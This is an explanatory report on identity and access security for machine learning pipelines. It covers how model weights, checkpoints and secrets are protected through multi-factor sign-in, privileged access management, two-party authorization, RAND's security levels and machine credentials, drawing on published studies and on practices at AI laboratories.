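# Identity and access security for machine learning pipelines: protecting model weights, training infrastructure and secrets

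## Model weights, training pipelines and the credentials that reach them

Identity and access security governs which people and programs may use a system and what they may do there. In machine learning, the most valuable thing it protects is a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model if they also have the code to run it and its architecture (the layout of the network), which they may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at perhaps half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

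Model weights are stored as files for most of their life, and the usual way to access a file is through an account. A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, token, certificate or cryptographic key. A secret is a credential that software stores and uses, such as a signing key. Anyone who holds the right credential can read, copy or alter the weights without breaking any encryption.

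### From raw data to a public service

Consider a language model with one trillion parameters. At two bytes per number, its weights fill two terabytes.

Work on a model begins with data. Engineers and contractors collect or buy text, then filter and label it, with automated jobs doing most of the handling. The assets at this stage are the datasets and the code that cleans them. People sign in with company accounts, and the jobs use storage keys and data suppliers' access keys. There are no weights to steal yet, but some of the code may later run inside the training cluster with the cluster's permissions.

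To start training, a researcher signs in, receives a token that expires after some hours, and uses it to submit a job to a scheduler, the program that shares out a cluster's machines. The job then runs under its own machine identity, not a person's, and presents its own token or certificate. During training, the weights are in the memory of the chips running the job, where both the researchers who launched it and the engineers who administer the machines can reach them. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a setup of this kind, in which research environments run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Azure Entra ID handles identity, and Kubernetes coordinates the work.

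Hardware fails during long runs, so a training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point. Every checkpoint is a working model, though a less finished one. The job needs permission to write to the checkpoint store and to use its encryption key, and the researchers who follow the run need permission to read the checkpoints.

One checkpoint eventually becomes the release candidate. A model registry, a catalog of versions, links the candidate's name to a specific file and records who approved it. Release engineers and deployment programs write to the registry using deployment tokens and often a signing key that certifies the file. In addition to the risk of theft, anyone who can write to the registry can replace the approved model with an altered one.

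Most people who evaluate a model only ask it questions, which requires a key to its API, the interface through which programs send it requests. Testers who study its internals or retrain it need the weights, so they need a credential for the checkpoint store or for a tool that can read it. Some testers work for outside organizations. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, contains a matrix relating such access to risk. It distinguishes the model (the trained network and its weights) from the system that a company builds around it. Testers of the system do not need credentials that can read the weight file.

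Once the model is in service, servers load the weights under a machine identity that must be able to decrypt them whenever a server restarts. Customers hold API keys that only let them query the model, and on-call engineers hold emergency rights. Sometimes a separate organization runs the model on its own premises, and the weights are then only as safe as that organization's accounts. RAND treats this as one of five environments in which weights need protection, along with training, research, internal use and the public API.

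### What encryption leaves open

A request to access a model checkpoint goes through two checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines what that identity may do. Ideally, authorization follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each identity only the access its task needs and only for as long as the task lasts.

Encryption at rest, meaning encryption of stored files, depends on both authentication and authorization. In a common design, the store encrypts each checkpoint with a data key and keeps only an encrypted copy of that key. The master key that encrypts the data key never leaves a separate key management service. When a researcher requests a checkpoint, the store forwards her request to this service, which verifies her token, checks that her identity may use the master key, and returns the decrypted data key. The store then decrypts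 the checkpoint and sends her the weights.

Encrypting stored model weights protects them from a thief who takes the disk or a hacker who copies the raw storage but cannot call the key service. Anyone who presents an authorized researcher's token can still get the weights, because the token is all the service checks. Access therefore depends on who can use the key, and that group may be larger than its managers suppose. Experts told RAND that even in heavily defended systems, a few people in operations, legal or law enforcement roles may hold "break glass" access, an emergency or compliance right that can extend to every relevant encryption key. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses many of the other defenses and some of the departments that hold it have little technical skill.

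Weights are also exposed while the model runs, because ordinary chips can only compute with decrypted numbers. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during this step. The chip generates the key inside a sealed area, keeps it there, and runs only audited code that returns the model's answers and cannot output the weights. No employee's account can then decrypt the weights, and the most important permission becomes the one to change the audited code. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the technique was valuable. In mid-2024, however, it was not ready for production use on AI chips, and the existing versions did not protect against physical attack.

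### The insider and the outsider who looks like one

An insider is an employee, contractor or partner who misuses access given for work. Insiders pass authentication because they are who they claim to be, and they pass authorization because a manager granted them access. Access checks cannot detect the purpose for which they use it.

The second threat is an outsider who steals an employee's credential. The outsider's requests to the key management service are identical to the employee's. Requiring a physical security key at sign-in hinders the outsider but not the employee who owns the key. Other defenses work against both. RAND observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them, which is a good reason to design controls for insiders first, even at a company that trusts its staff.

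The threats also overlap in practice. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee by posing as a campaign for transparency or slower AI progress, with a story matched to the employee's convictions. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who mean no harm but make mistakes or handle credentials carelessly.

Research makes access harder to restrict. OpenAI writes that its research environments must protect weights from theft while giving researchers enough access to be productive. Few bank employees need the whole customer database to do their jobs, but much of the work in an AI laboratory involves reading and modifying the weights. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) gives its users full access to the weights.

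Teams on a shared cluster run jobs on the same machines, so a fault in the isolation between jobs can expose one team's model to another team's code. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one process read data another had left in GPU memory, possibly including model weights.

Attackers can also target extra copies of model weights. A researcher may duplicate a checkpoint for an experiment meant to last a week, then leave the copy on a server that the security team does not know about. RAND lists such copies as a separate attack route and cites a precedent from outside AI, in which attackers took Uber user data through database backups kept in a less secure environment outside the company's live service.

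The last difficulty is that machine learning code depends on many third-party packages, which run with the permissions of whoever launched the job. Flaws in Ray, a framework that leading AI companies use to spread work over many machines, let attackers compromise models and reach sensitive data. An attacker who hijacks a job this way may not need to steal a credential, because the job already has one.

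### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public attempt to classify these threats. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four of the categories, with 16 vectors in total, directly concern credentials, access control and insiders.

Attackers compromise existing credentials in four ways: tricking people into revealing them, guessing passwords, finding exposed credentials, and using initial access to gain broader privileges. These methods can be combined with others, as in the breach of the password manager LastPass. Attackers exploited outdated media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. They then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material.

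Another four undermine the access control system itself, for example by forging its tokens, as the SolarWinds attackers did with Microsoft's cloud. Three bypass it through misconfiguration, extra copies, or a weaker route such as password recovery. The remaining five are what RAND calls human intelligence: bribery or persuasion, extortion, placing an agent in a job, leverage over the organization, and access that its own leaders approve. Insiders can also be involved in many of the other categories.

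RAND then defines five classes of attacker and a security level (SL) to match each. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main access controls it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Access only for relevant groups of staff; least privilege by role; a second sign-in factor; a log of access to the weights |
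| SL2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only; keys in a key management system; hardware security keys at sign-in; records of all sensitive interactions; control of stray copies |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | No direct read access, even for authorized staff; approval by a second person; rights that lapse unless renewed; no access for third-party services; an insider threat program |
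| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; a waiting period for changes to the code that touches the weights; stricter vetting of people with direct access |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and state support | No one alone with the system; no recovery route for lost keys; protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence |

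The important step is from SL2 to SL3. RAND excludes insiders from the SL2 threat model, though it calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL2 allows the full relevant development team to access sensitive assets, so an AI developer can meet every SL2 control and still be vulnerable to theft by any member of that team.

SL3 addresses this by separating use of the weights from possession of them. Staff work through reviewed functions that are hard to misuse for copying, run their own code under a cap on output, or use machines with no outside connection. RAND would limit the capped access to at most 100 people, the isolated machines to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND responds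 that tighter interfaces ease the trade-off, which seems right for routine fine-tuning but less obviously so for exploratory research, where nobody knows in advance which functions the work will need.

SL5 removes the break-glass account, so if staff lose the key, the data cannot be recovered. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this level.

The framework's list of attack vectors is partly based on actual events. RAND looked for real uses of each vector, and included one without public evidence only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely or several attested to secret cases. Most of the precedents come from other industries and from espionage. The credential thefts are fairly relevant to AI developers, who use the same kinds of sign-in systems and cloud services as the victims. The spy cases show that recruitment happens, but not how often it would happen in an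 AI laboratory.

RAND based its security levels on interviews with 32 experts (31 in the concluding chapter) and rounds of feedback. It describes its feasibility scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not mathematical averages. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about SL4 and SL5, where views ranged from thinking SL3 would suffice against any attacker to thinking nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND did not compare theft rates between organizations with and without the controls. It says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which matters when companies cite them in public commitments.

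### Secrets that fit in a conversation

The size of a weight file helps its defenders, because two terabytes take time to move and someone may notice. The know-how behind a model lacks this protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it algorithmic insight, meaning the techniques, methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of the most valuable insights are short enough to explain over the phone. The same training recipe may also exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories, and a thief needs to get it from only one of them.

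A cap on outgoing data does little to stop someone from sending an insight that fits in a paragraph. Revocation, which makes a credential invalid before it expires, closes a departing employee's account but doesn't remove what the employee remembers. Six of the 44 attack vectors in the 2026 report are new and specific to insights, including drawing information out of people in conversation, reading over a shoulder, and the risk from former employees. Company AI tools can also expose restricted material. For example, a coding assistant with broad access to the codebase can reveal material that a user isn't authorized to open, in effect giving the user the assistant's permissions.

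The paper's main remedy is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the second of its five levels, staff informally share research only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal compartments, which the identity system enforces, and just-in-time access, which grants privileged rights on request for a short period. At the fourth, encryption separates the compartments so that no single insider can assemble the whole, and at the fifth, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. Compartmentalization hinders research because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A developer can reasonably choose a higher level for its weights than for its insights.

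A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while a stolen technique is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. However, the technique can improve every model that person trains afterwards.

These levels are also based on judgment. Twenty experts took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. Participants rated, yes or no, whether an attack was feasible and whether defenses could mitigate it, and the researchers combined these ratings into a five-point scale. Experts rated exposed credentials, misconfiguration, social engineering and former employees as feasible routes even for amateurs, which fits the breach record in other industries. They disagreed sharply about whether the strictest measures are worth the lost productivity. The report's table of participants' expertise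 lists only one person for AI research, the work those measures would disrupt most.

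## How people sign in and obtain privileged access

At RAND's third security level, staff can no longer read the weights directly and need a second person's approval to access them. Enforcing this requires reliable sign-in, so that each request comes from the employee named on it. It also requires privileged access management (PAM), the tools and rules that staff use to request privileged access and the company uses to approve, time-limit, monitor and withdraw it. Privileged access lets its holder read or change critical assets, or change other people's access.

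### One engineer's request

Suppose a new model gives odd answers on one type of server, and an engineer wants to compare one layer of the protected checkpoint with the copy loaded on those servers.

She signs in from her company laptop with a password and a hardware security key, a small device that stores a private cryptographic key and never releases it. The login server sends a random number. Her browser adds the domain of the page she is visiting, the device signs both when she touches it, and the server checks the signature against the public key it recorded when she enrolled. A fake login page can capture her password, but the real site will reject any signature the page obtains because it contains the fake page's domain. One-time codes lack this protection. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, point out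 that an app that generates codes cannot detect which domain its user is visiting. If a victim types a valid code into a fake page, the attacker can use it at the real site before it expires.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something the user knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a security key; and something she is, such as a fingerprint.

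The login server also checks the laptop. A certificate tied to the laptop's security chip proves that the company manages it, and management software reports whether disk encryption is on and recent updates are installed. A thief who has her password and security key still can't sign in from his own machine, but he can if he has malware running on her laptop.

Signing in gives an employee access to email, source code and the job scheduler, but not to model checkpoints. To read one layer of a checkpoint for four hours, she files a request that states the checkpoint, operation, duration and reason, and links to the incident ticket. The reason is more useful if software can check it. Google Cloud lets its staff access customer data only with an active, valid business justification, and it refuses anyone who cites a closed case or one they have no direct link to.

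A policy program then compares the request with written rules. It checks whether her role makes her eligible, whether four hours is within the limit for this checkpoint, and whether her laptop still meets the standard. It can refuse a request that breaks the rules before anyone has to review it.

If the request passes, the system sends it to a second authorized person, who signs in with their own security key, sees the exact request, and approves or refuses it. This is called two-party authorization. The approval should apply only to that request, so that changing the checkpoint or the duration afterwards voids the approval.

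The system now issues a credential that works for one checkpoint, one operation and four hours. In a good design, a broker, a program that sits between her and the checkpoint store, holds the credential, runs the comparison and returns the result, so neither the credential nor the weight file reaches her laptop. A broker that offers only "compare this layer" leaves little opportunity for theft, while one that opens a command line on a machine with the weights lets her do whatever the credential allows. The broker is also the natural place to record the session.

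The credential expires after four hours, so nobody has to remember to withdraw it. But some systems check a credential only when a connection opens, so a connection opened just before expiry can stay open for days unless the broker closes it. A training job she launched may also keep running, because it has its own machine identity and credentials.

### Permanent rights, roles and emergency accounts

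In the older arrangement, access does not expire. An administrator adds an engineer to a group once, and she can read a model checkpoint at any time until someone removes her, which may be long after she has changed teams. With just-in-time access, she is eligible to request access but cannot read the checkpoint until the system grants her request.

If an engineer needs a checkpoint for eight hours a month, permanent access leaves it open to her account for about 730 hours, and just-in-time access removes about 99% of that time. The security gain is smaller than that figure suggests, because a thief who controls her account can also request access. But the thief must then invent a reason and wait for a colleague to approve it, and both are recorded. If the system approves requests automatically, the record is the only one of these safeguards left. Google Cloud has a commercial interest in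 just-in-time access because it sells a tool for it, but its argument that always-on permissions seem harmless and lead to misuse is sound.

Companies usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "evaluation engineer", and assign those roles to people. Roles tend to grow too broad, because an engineer who can't find the right narrow role will ask for a broad one that is sure to work. OpenAI tried to fix this in 2024 by building GPT-4 into its access service. When an employee searched for a resource, the model suggested specific roles that would give access to it. People checked the suggestion when the employee chose a role and, for some roles, again at approval.

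If the approval service fails during an outage, the engineers who could repair it may be unable to get in, so companies keep the emergency or "break-glass" accounts that worried RAND's experts. The usual precautions are to lock the credential in a safe, alert people outside the on-call team whenever someone uses it, review each use, and replace the credential afterwards. But the alert comes only after someone has gained access, and they may already be copying out two terabytes of weights. A sensible restriction is to let the emergency account restart the approval service but not read checkpoints, since few outages require a person to read weights in bulk.

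### Stealing the session instead of the password

After the engineer signs in, the server gives her browser a session token so that she does not have to touch her security key at every click. In most systems this is a bearer token, which the server accepts from anyone who presents it. Malware on her laptop can copy the token from the browser's storage, and an attacker can then load it into his own browser and continue her session. MFA does not stop him because the session has already passed that check.

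Slides on 2025 insurance claims from the website of NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, warn that stolen session tokens and API keys can keep attackers logged in after the victim resets the password, unless the company also revokes the sessions. The slides also warn about attackers who exploit help desks and about weaker sign-in methods that companies leave enabled as a fallback, such as text-message codes. Even if a company issues hardware keys to everyone, an attacker can still get in by phoning the help desk and persuading it to register a new device.

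The technical remedies are short token lifetimes, a fresh touch of the security key before any sensitive action, and tokens bound to the device. With binding, the laptop's security chip must sign each request, so a copied token doesn't work on another device. None of this stops an attacker who works through an infected laptop while its owner is signed in. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* describes a newer design in which security policies can require further proof from a person or AI agent, or contain them, during a session. Google reports that early internal deployments improved detection of access abuse.

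### The case for a second approver

Suppose 100 people can each read the weights on their own, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of turning against the company in a given year. The chance that nobody turns is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 9.5%.

Now suppose that every read needs approval from two people. The chance that exactly one of the 100 turns against the organization is 100 × 0.001 × 0.999^99, or about 9.06%, but one person can no longer approve a read alone. Subtracting this from the 9.5% chance that at least one person turns leaves about a 0.46% chance that two or more do. Requiring a second approver therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 20.

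The 0.1% rate is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement, and the size of the benefit depends on it. At 1% per person, the chance of at least one bad insider is 63% and the chance of at least two is 26%, which is only 2.4 times lower. Two-party authorization therefore helps most when staff are already trustworthy. It also helps more when the group is smaller. At the original 0.1%, cutting the group from 100 people to 20 reduces the chance of at least one bad insider about fivefold, to 2.0%, and the chance of at least two about 25-fold, to 0.019%.

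The 0.46% figure is too pessimistic in one respect. Two people who become corrupt separately and secretly don't know about each other, and each would run a serious risk by asking around. If the system assigns approvers at random from the group, a corrupt engineer's request has a 1 in 99 chance of going to the one other corrupt person.

In other respects the figure is much too optimistic. It assumes, first, that an honest approver always refuses a malicious request. Someone who sees forty routine requests a week soon stops reading them, and the malicious one looks routine because the insider's job provides a genuine reason for it. If honest approvers let through a share *q* of malicious requests, the risk becomes 0.46% + 9.06% × *q*. When *q* is 5%, the risk roughly doubles, to about 0.9%. When *q* is 50%, the risk is about 5%, roughly half the original risk. An insider who can choose the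 approver will choose the least attentive one, which raises *q*.

The assumption that employees turn independently is equally doubtful, because colleagues share grievances and political convictions, and one can recruit another. The average chance of turning could stay at 0.1%, with half of it coming from an event that has a 1% chance of happening and makes every employee 5% likely to turn. The chance of at least one bad insider would then fall to 5.9%, because the risk is concentrated in that event, but the chance of at least two would rise from 0.46% to 1.1%, making the two-person rule less than half as effective.

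An outsider needs two accounts rather than a corrupt insider, and the method that got him the first will often get him the second. If he sends a convincing fake login page to all 100 people and each has a 3% chance of falling for it, he has a 95% chance of getting at least one account and an 81% chance of getting at least two. Requiring a second approver therefore hardly helps against him. Hardware keys do help, because they make the fake page useless, and so does requiring the approval to come from a different managed device. The 0.46% figure for insiders is only relevant once sign-in is strong enough to tie each account to one person.

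If five of the 100 can change the approval system's rules alone, any one of them can remove the second approver or grant themselves access, and the total risk doubles to about 0.92%. The remedy is to require two-party authorization for changes to the system's settings, its code and the list of approvers. Adding a third approver does not limit what administrators can do alone, and three people who approve by habit are not much better than two, even though the chance of three bad insiders is only 0.015%.

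Requiring a second person to approve access reliably adds a witness. An insider who could once copy a checkpoint unobserved must now give a false reason to a colleague who may remember it, which probably deters some people whom the approver would have failed to catch. Approval also causes delay, and both the delay and the temptation to approve without looking grow with the number of requests. Two-party authorization therefore works best when it is rarely needed. If a broker handles routine comparisons and fine-tuning without exposing the weights, approvers can concentrate on the few requests that do expose them.

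### Field studies of sign-in

Sign-in has the best evidence of any part of this chain. Doerfler and colleagues, five from Google and two from New York University, studied more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts between February and May 2018. They took lists of accounts whose passwords attackers had stolen or tried, found the attackers' logins afterwards, and recorded which extra challenge Google's system had posed and whether the attacker passed it. The data covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to attackers using phished passwords, and 453 to attackers who targeted specific victims.

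| Challenge | Attempts with phished passwords stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Give the phone number on file | 26% (±1) | 50% (±20) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 96% (±1) | 76% (±6) |
| Prompt on a registered phone | 99% (±1) | 90% (±9) |
| Security key | 100% (±28) | Both of 2 attacks |

About a quarter of the targeted attempts, which are the ones that resemble an attack on an AI developer, got past a text-message code. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that phone prompts did better because they show the type and location of the device trying to sign in.

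The perfect score for security keys is based on very little data. A margin of error of 28 points corresponds to about a dozen challenges, and there were only two targeted attacks. A stronger reason to trust security keys is that the signature contains the domain. The study has other limits. Google's system chose the strongest challenge each account could support, so people with better-protected accounts got better challenges. An attacker who gave up or switched to another challenge counted as stopped. The accounts were also personal, and their owners had no security team or managed laptops.

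The researchers also measured how these challenges affected legitimate users. Among people who already used two-factor sign-in, 67% of security-key challenges succeeded, although almost everyone who presented a key passed. The rest abandoned the attempt or chose another method, many presumably because they had left the key somewhere else. Over 97% of all users got in within a short time. Lockouts like these give companies a reason to keep the weak fallback methods that attackers look for.

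*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of company accounts. It examined Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations, from April to September 2022. All six authors work for Microsoft, which sells the service. A specialist team reviewed a sample of suspicious sessions and found 1,525 compromised accounts with multifactor authentication (MFA) and 15,195 without it.

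To estimate totals, the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use to count drug users. They divided each number by the estimated share of its whole group that the review had captured. This gave about 59,000 compromised accounts with MFA, or 0.0079% of such accounts, and about 7.1 million without it, or 1.0071%. They calculated the reduction in risk the way one calculates a vaccine's effectiveness:

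1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%

In the accounts that the team reviewed, compromises without MFA outnumbered those with it by ten to one. Scaling raised the ratio to 119 to one, because the researchers multiplied the MFA count by about 39 and the other count by about 466. An error in either multiplier would change the result considerably. The researchers also did not assign MFA at random. An administrator who turns it on probably also removes old accounts and watches for odd logins, and the 99.22% figure includes the effects of those measures. The paper's finding that over 99.99% of accounts with MFA stayed secure is less striking than it seems, because most accounts had no serious attacker and almost 99% of accounts without MFA stayed secure too.

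A second analysis is closer to the threat to weights because the attackers already had the password. Among accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 that had MFA and that attackers had demonstrably tried to enter. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attacks. It failed in 1.66% of cases with text messages and in just under 1% with Microsoft's authenticator app. The researchers report no result for hardware keys. They also did not separate opportunists, who move on when a leaked password fails, from targeted attackers, such as a state intelligence service that wants one laboratory's weights and will keep trying.

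These two studies provide strong evidence for using MFA against stolen passwords and moderate evidence for preferring stronger forms of it. They provide no evidence about insiders or two-party authorization.

### What insurance claims show about privileged access

There is less evidence on PAM itself, and much of it comes from insurance. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan, compared security questionnaires from the firm's clients with US insurance claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. For each yes-or-no question, the analysts divided the incident rate among firms that answered "no" by the rate among those that answered "yes", so a result above one means that firms with the control had fewer incidents.

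Automated hardening, software that keeps enforcing secure settings on every machine, ranked first with a ratio of 5.58. A question about privileged access management (PAM) ranked second with 2.92. About 35% of firms answered "yes" to that question, and 9.6% of all firms had an incident. If those figures describe the same firms, the 2.92 ratio implies that about 4% of firms with the control had an incident, compared with about 12% of firms without it.

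The 2.92 covers only one part of PAM, because the question asked whether the firm uses a tool to manage administrator rights on its own desktops and laptops. Such a tool stops malware on an employee's machine from installing itself with full rights, which is useful against ransomware. It has little to do with approvals, time limits or brokers, so the result is almost no evidence of whether two-party authorization protects a checkpoint.

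The comparison is also badly confounded. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation and warned that the controls are correlated in practice. Two-thirds of firms did not restrict administrator rights on laptops, and those that did were probably careful in other ways that the calculation leaves out. Differences between industries may also explain part of the 2.92. Only 16% of educational organizations had the tool, and 18.8% of all educational organizations had an incident, twice the overall rate, but education also lagged on staff training, endpoint security and several other controls.

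The MFA results show how far such comparisons can mislead. Requiring MFA for all administrator accounts scored 0.85, so the firms that did this had slightly more incidents than those that did not. Marsh McLennan interpreted this as no discernible effect, and reported a better score of 1.44 for firms that used MFA for remote access, administrators and sensitive data together. MFA on administrator accounts probably does help, but firms that attract more attacks, or have already had one, are probably quicker to adopt it. The same kind of bias could affect the 2.92 score for PAM.

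In *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise with thousands of organizations and found that the five most effective controls were hardening, endpoint detection (software that spots attacks on laptops and servers), logging and monitoring, staff training, and planning for incidents. PAM was no longer near the top. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to have a breach than firms with other MFA. That difference is much smaller than the one between phone prompts and text messages in Google's data on targeted attacks, but Marsh McLennan's figure covers all breaches, including the many that never involve a login page.

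By then, comparing firms with and without MFA had also become less informative, because few firms lacked it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports adoption rates of nearly 90% to 100%. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) accordingly emphasizes the scope and strength of MFA, and reports the best results at organizations that enforce phishing-resistant forms on all accounts.

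Many of these sources have a commercial interest in the findings. Insurers want to know which controls prevent losses, which counts in favor of their data. But a broker also earns money from cover and advice, and firms that fill in its questionnaire know that a "yes" may get them a better price. Companies then use the findings in marketing. Oliver Wyman's *The Imperative Of Privileged Access Management*, from a sister company of Marsh, cites Marsh's ranking of PAM as a top-five control. It also repeats a claim that 74% of breaches involve abuse of privileged credentials, which comes from a survey of IT decision makers by Centrify, a company that sold PAM software. In Okta's *New report*, a promotional piece from an identity software vendor, the head of Marsh McLennan's cyber risk center calls a strong approach to identity security "an essential investment".

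For AI developers, the insurance data support general diligence more than any particular tool. Quiet theft of model weights, the event that matters most, may never lead to an insurance claim, so even a much better study of claims could miss it.

### What Google, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have published

Google has gone furthest in describing how to run services without giving engineers direct access to production, the live systems that serve users. Engineers instead work through tools that make predictable, controlled changes, a goal that Google's book on secure and reliable systems calls "Zero Touch". For example, an engineer restarts a group of servers through a tool, which can block the request if it would take down too many at once. Google notes that this needs extensive automation, new safe interfaces and resilient systems for multi-party approval. Without these, engineers who lose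 direct access may be unable to do their work.

Google Cloud applies similar rules to staff who might see customers' data. It denies them system access by default, and any access it grants is temporary, limited to what the role requires, and subject to multi-party approval. These designs suit production work, which repeats the same few hundred operations, better than exploratory research on a model.

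In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind note that many people end up with access to model weights because data collection, training and later refinement involve many teams. They propose applying least privilege and requiring security keys at sign-in. They also describe a dedicated team that continuously reviews who can access each part of the infrastructure and how each person uses that access, looking for rights to remove and for unusual behavior that might be an early sign of social engineering.

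In the longer term, Shah and colleagues want to limit the number of people who can access the weights on their own. They want researchers to do ordinary model development through interfaces that security engineers can concentrate on hardening. Programs that use the weights would also go through a narrow interface. This would extend the broker from the engineer's request to all of model development. They describe the approach as exploratory and do not report how many people at Google DeepMind can still read weights alone.

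Building such interfaces is likely to be slow. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Access control was among eight areas that respondents considered highly important but did not expect $10 million over two years to advance much. This is weak evidence, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part and most areas had a handful of ratings, but it is consistent with Google's account of how much automation Zero Touch requires.

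OpenAI's 2024 description of its research infrastructure is the most concrete of the three on approvals, though it is now dated. OpenAI had built a service called AccessManager, which sent each access request to the approvers listed in the policy for that resource. Access to storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period unless someone renewed it. The identity system could prompt for further verification when a session began and flag unusual logins.

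OpenAI also required multi-party approval for changes to the code that configured its infrastructure. An engineer could not merge a change into the deployment branch alone, and automated checks restored the expected configuration, usually several times a day. This addresses part of the administrator problem, because anyone who wants to weaken the controls through that code needs a colleague's approval, and the checks undo changes made outside it. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with compensating controls, where research needed them. Such exceptions are reasonable, but they tend to weaken a strict policy, and OpenAI did not publish how many it granted. OpenAI said that an outside consultancy and its own attack team had tested the environment, but it did not give the results.

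OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the main elements. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, MFA, multi-party approval and detailed logging. It adds that only authorized staff may reach model parameters through an interface, and that OpenAI regularly reviews who is authorized and limits the rate of access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI uses YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key, for sign-in to protect its employees and infrastructure from phishing, and now also requires them for eligible outside users of its cybersecurity program.

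## How training jobs, services and AI agents prove who they are

Hardware security keys need a person to touch them, so they don't work for a training job that restarts overnight or a server that reloads a model after a crash. These programs need another way to prove their machine identities.

### The first credential

A job that reads a private dataset needs a credential for the data store. Engineers can keep that credential in a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials and gives them to authorized programs. But the job must first authenticate to the secrets manager, which takes another credential that engineers also have to store. Encrypting that credential only creates a decryption key to protect. *Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) compares this to the anecdote about a world that rests on a turtle, which rests on another turtle, and so on.

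An administrator can supply the first secret by typing it into each machine during setup. That works for ten servers, but not for a cluster that constantly replaces failed machines. Building the secret into the software is worse, because people copy source code and disk images, and some of the copies become public.

Feldman and colleagues' solution relies on information that other systems already hold. The cloud provider has a record of which machines it started, and each machine's operating system tracks which programs are running. If both confirm this information to an issuer, the job can receive an identity without presenting any secret.

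### Five kinds of machine credential

| Method | Who issues it | What it is bound to | How long it lasts | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static key in a configuration file | An administrator, through the cloud provider | Nothing | Until someone revokes it | Everything the key's account can do, from anywhere |
| Role attached to a server | The cloud provider | The role, which many servers can share | A limited time, with automatic renewal | The role's permissions until the credentials expire |
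| Kubernetes service-account token | The cluster's control software | One pod and one intended recipient | Nominally an hour, but often much longer | The service account's permissions at that recipient |
| Federation by OpenID Connect | The job's home platform signs a token, and the cloud exchanges it for another | Attributes of the job | A short time | Whatever the cloud grants to those attributes, until expiry |
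| SPIFFE certificate | A SPIRE server, after checking the machine and the program | A private key | An hour by default | Nothing without the private key; with it, one program's identity until expiry |

Static keys are common because they work everywhere and need almost no setup. They are hard to rotate because every program that uses a key must switch to the new one, and missing a program can cause an outage. Many keys therefore stay in use for years, and some leak publicly.

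Attaching a role to a server avoids having to distribute a key. A program on an Amazon Web Services (AWS) server can request temporary credentials from a local address, the metadata service, according to *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*. AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. The weakness is that the identity belongs to the machine. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, a server can have only one role, so if four teams share a server, that role must include every permission the four teams need. Someone who steals the temporary credentials can also use them on another machine unless a separate policy prevents it.

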